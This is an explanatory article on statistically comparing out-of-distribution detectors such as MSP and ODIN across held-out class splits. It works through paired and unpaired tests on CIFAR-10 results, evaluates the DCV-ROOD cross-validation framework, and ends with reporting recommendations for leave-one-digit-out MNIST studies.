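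With a standard deviation of 1.29 points, an average over five splits has a standard error of about 0.58. The MSP results from Neal and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, differ by 1.6 points. If both averages are this uncertain, the standard error of the gap is 0.82 points. The gap is about twice its standard error, which is only weak evidence of a real difference when each average comes from five splits.

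Two papers that each draw five of the 210 possible splits at random have about an 11% chance of sharing any. *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition* (2021) warns that averages over five random splits can vary a lot, and it lists the digits it used. In one of its splits, the unknown digits are 0, 1, 5 and 9, so the detector has to tell an unknown 9 from a known 4, which many other splits don't require. Averages from different sets of five splits are therefore not directly comparable. *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition* (2022) publishes its splits for this reason and asks researchers to use predefined splits in later papers.

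Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how often chance determines which detector scores best. They first ran MSP with 100 random seeds on each of the five MNIST splits used by Miller and colleagues. AUROC differed between splits, as expected, but it also varied considerably between seeds on the same split.

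They then ran 1,000 random splits on each of several colour datasets, using five detectors: MSP, ODIN, temperature scaling (which ODIN also uses), OpenMax (which adds an output for "other") and Monte Carlo dropout (which averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off). They drew five of these results per detector, noted which detector had the highest average, and repeated the draw 10,000 times.

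Five splits are too few to identify the best detector reliably, because the winner often changes with the choice of splits. Temperature scaling, OpenMax and ODIN each had a substantial chance of winning on every dataset. On TinyImageNet, every detector, including MSP, won more than 15% of the time when compared by area under the precision-recall curve.

Kirchheim and colleagues also counted how many splits a statistical test needed to find a significant difference in AUROC between two detectors. Five or fewer splits were enough for only six pairs of detectors, and even 1,000 were too few for some pairs. However, they used Welch's t-test, which treats the two detectors' results as independent samples, so variation in difficulty between splits counts as noise even when it affects both detectors. Comparing the detectors on each split removes this shared variation and may require far fewer splits.

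### An example with MSP and ODIN

Ahmed and Courville scored MSP and ODIN on the same ten CIFAR-10 holdouts. The table gives average precision.

| Held-out class | MSP | ODIN | ODIN minus MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 43.30% | 48.23% | +4.93 |
| Automobile | 14.13% | 13.47% | −0.66 |
| Bird | 46.55% | 50.59% | +4.04 |
| Cat | 38.06% | 38.97% | +0.91 |
| Deer | 49.11% | 53.03% | +3.92 |
| Dog | 25.39% | 24.41% | −0.98 |
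| Frog | 40.91% | 42.21% | +1.30 |
| Horse | 36.18% | 36.78% | +0.60 |
| Ship | 28.35% | 30.61% | +2.26 |
| Truck | 27.17% | 28.01% | +0.84 |
| Average | 34.92% | 36.63% | +1.72 |

ODIN wins on eight of the ten classes, by an average of 1.7 points. To judge whether this could be luck, we can calculate a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this uneven if neither detector were really better. Researchers often call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

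Welch's test, which ignores the pairing, gives a p-value of about 0.75, because the scores vary so much between classes that the standard error of the gap is 5.3 points. But most of that variation affects both detectors alike, since automobiles are hard for both and deer are easy for both. The differences in the last column have a standard deviation of only 2.0 points, so their average has a standard error of 0.64 points.

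Three common paired tests give different answers:

| Test | What it uses | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Which detector won on each class | 0.11 |
| Signed-rank test | Who won, and the order of the differences by size | 0.037 |
| Paired t-test | The differences themselves | 0.025 |

In the sign test, p is the probability that ten tosses of a fair coin come out at least as uneven as 8 to 2. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 112 do, so p is 112/1,024, or about 0.11.

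For the signed-rank test, we rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs. ODIN's two losses are the second and fifth smallest, so their ranks add to 7. If every difference were equally likely to favour either detector, all 1,024 patterns of wins and losses would be equally likely, and in 19 of them the ranks of ODIN's losses add to 7 or less. We double this to allow for an equally uneven result in MSP's favour, which gives p = 38/1,024.

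The t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, which gives 1.72/0.64, or 2.7. It assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve.

The p-values differ because ODIN's losses were small and some of its wins were large. In the sign test, a loss of 0.66 points on automobiles counts as much as a win of 4.93 on airplanes. The other two tests give the larger wins more weight. Researchers should choose the test before seeing the results, so that they aren't tempted to report whichever p-value suits their argument.

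All three p-values are approximate, because the tests assume that the ten differences are independent. They aren't, since any two of the training sets share eight of their nine known classes. If each pair of differences has a correlation of ρ, the t-test's ratio of 2.7 should be multiplied by

√((1 − ρ) / (1 + 9ρ))

Even a correlation of 0.1 would raise the p-value from 0.025 to about 0.10. The ten differences alone can't show what the real correlation is.

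The ten classes aren't a random sample of unfamiliar objects either. A researcher who only wants to know which detector has the higher average on these ten classes has tested all of them, so the only uncertainty comes from the training runs and the images. The p-values above matter when the researcher wants to generalize from these ten classes to others.

Ahmed and Courville repeated the comparison on STL-10, where ODIN beat MSP on seven of ten classes, by an average of 1.2 points. The same three tests give p-values of 0.34, 0.16 and 0.11. ODIN also did better on CIFAR-10, but the evidence from STL-10 is weaker, and it isn't independent of the CIFAR-10 result because the two datasets share nine classes. ODIN is probably slightly better than MSP on this kind of test, but these results aren't enough to be sure.

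### How many holdouts are enough?

If only five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are used as holdouts, ODIN has a higher average than MSP for all 252 possible choices, but its lead ranges from 0.14 to 3.29 points. If one paper tested MSP on five randomly chosen classes and another tested ODIN on five chosen separately at random, MSP would appear better more than a third of the time.

The number of holdouts a comparison needs therefore depends on whether both detectors are tested on the same ones. With the average gap and spread in the table, a paired t-test would reach significance after about eight holdouts, while Welch's test would need about 365 for each detector. If the gap were half as large, even the paired test would need about 24 holdouts, more than the ten that MNIST allows when digits are left out one at a time.

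Ten splits can be enough when the gap is large and consistent. In the MNIST results that Barker and colleagues list, ADAE beats GANomaly on nine digits and ties with it on the digit 4, with an average lead of seven points. A sign test that leaves out the tie gives a p-value of 0.004.

### Cross-validation for known and unknown classes

Cross-validation offers another way to get more from a limited dataset. In its ordinary form, the researcher divides the data into K parts called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining fold, and repeats until each fold has been the test fold. DCV-ROOD, the framework of Urrea-Castaño and colleagues, adapts this to OOD detection by dividing known and unknown data in different ways:

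1. Choose which classes are known and which are unknown.
2. Divide the images of the known classes into K folds, keeping the same proportion of each class in every fold. This is called stratification.
3. Divide the unknown classes into K folds, keeping all the images of a class together.
4. Pair each known fold with an unknown fold.
5. Train the classifier on all but one of the known folds. A detector that uses outlier exposure also trains on the matching unknown folds.
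6. Test on the pair of folds left out, and repeat until each pair has had its turn.

Suppose the digits 0 to 5 are known, 6 to 9 are unknown, and K is 4. In each round, the detector trains on three quarters of the known images and is tested on the remaining quarter, together with one unknown digit. A detector that uses outlier exposure might also train on 6, 7 and 8 as examples to reject, then be tested on 9. Over the four rounds, each unknown digit appears in the test once.

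But the known digits stay the same in all four rounds, so the results don't show how well the detector would catch an unknown 4. The researcher still has to repeat the procedure with other digits held out. The method also needs at least as many unknown classes as folds, so it is unsuitable for leave-one-class-out, which has only one unknown class.

When classes belong to larger groups, as in CIFAR-100, a random choice of unknown classes might include a whole group. The known classes would then contain nothing similar, and the test would be too easy. The hierarchical version of DCV-ROOD avoids this by treating a fixed share of the classes in every group as unknown. With a share of 40%, a group of five classes has two unknown and three known. The procedure then spreads each group's unknown classes across the folds and stratifies the known images at the finest level of the hierarchy, such as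 dog breeds.

Urrea-Castaño and colleagues intend every group to appear in every unknown fold, which is possible only if each group has at least as many unknown classes as there are folds. One of their illustrations has four folds but only two unknown subclasses in each class, so each class must be missing from at least two folds.

### Does it agree with 100 repetitions?

To validate DCV-ROOD, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues compared it with a reference made from 100 random divisions of the data. They used eight detectors (28 pairs) on eleven combinations of known and unknown data, each with and without outlier exposure. For each pair, they checked whether the reference showed a significant difference, then whether each of ten DCV-ROOD runs agreed.

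The hit rate is the average number of runs, out of ten, that found a difference also present in the reference. The error rate is the average number that found a difference absent from the reference. The table gives both rates for two cut-offs.

| Measure | Hits, p ≤ 0.1 | Errors, p ≤ 0.1 | Hits, p ≤ 0.05 | Errors, p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share caught at 5% false positives | 9.86 | 1.00 | 9.84 | 2.00 |
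| AUROC | 8.91 | 1.60 | 9.24 | 0.86 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 8.86 | 0.50 | 9.28 | 1.70 |
| F1-score | 8.95 | 1.50 | 9.12 | 2.09 |
| Accuracy | 8.61 | 1.60 | 8.00 | 1.29 |

The hit rates are high, and the method needs much less computation, since a run with five folds trains five networks instead of 100. The errors are harder to interpret. In the first row, at the 0.05 cut-off, the reference found no significant difference between the detectors in nine pairs. The ten runs produced 18 errors on these pairs, 15 of them on two pairs. Nine runs found a difference between KNN and Relation, for which the reference p-value was 0.059, and six found one between Energy and Relation, for which it was 0.074.

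With a cut-off of 0.1, both differences count as significant, and the same kind of result for KNN and Relation counts as ten hits instead of nine errors. The F1-score gives a similar case, where all ten runs found a difference between fDBD and KNN and the reference p-value was 0.0501. Much of the error rate therefore comes from pairs close to the cut-off and doesn't show that DCV-ROOD finds differences that don't exist. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues suggest that some of these differences may be real ones that the reference missed.

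The reference p-values are also sensitive to how the test is done. The paper reports a Mann–Whitney test, which ignores pairing, but several of the p-values match those from a signed-rank test over the 22 settings (eleven combinations, each with and without outlier exposure). KNN and Relation both have published scores of 100.00% in two of those settings. Leaving out these two ties lowers their reference p-value from 0.059 to about 0.04, which would turn the nine errors into hits.

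All ten runs use the same datasets, so nine matching runs show that the procedure gives stable results on those datasets, but not that KNN and Relation would differ on new ones. Ten of the eleven combinations take their unknown images from another dataset, so every class of the known dataset stays known. The validation therefore provides little evidence about how much results change when a researcher holds out different digits.

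### Reporting a ten-digit study

Comparing more detectors makes it more likely that some difference will look significant by luck. Eight detectors form 28 pairs, so even if all eight were equally good, an average of 1.4 pairs would have a p-value below 0.05. The Holm correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses this correction as a check, and reports groups of top detectors that its tests can't separate, rather than a single winner.

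A researcher who compares detectors by leaving out each MNIST digit in turn should:

1. Run all ten holdouts, with the same trained networks for every detector that can share them. If there are three training runs per digit, average them before testing for significance, because treating them as 30 separate results would make the p-value too small.
2. Publish every detector's score for each digit, along with the average.
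3. Give the difference between the detectors for each digit, the average difference, and the result of a paired test chosen in advance. State that the p-value is approximate because the training sets overlap.
4. Give the share of unknown images in each test set, which readers need in order to interpret average precision.
5. State whether the error bars cover images, training runs or classes.
6. Publish the splits, including which images went into the training, validation and test sets, and the random seeds. If the study also holds out several digits at once, list the known and unknown digits in each split.
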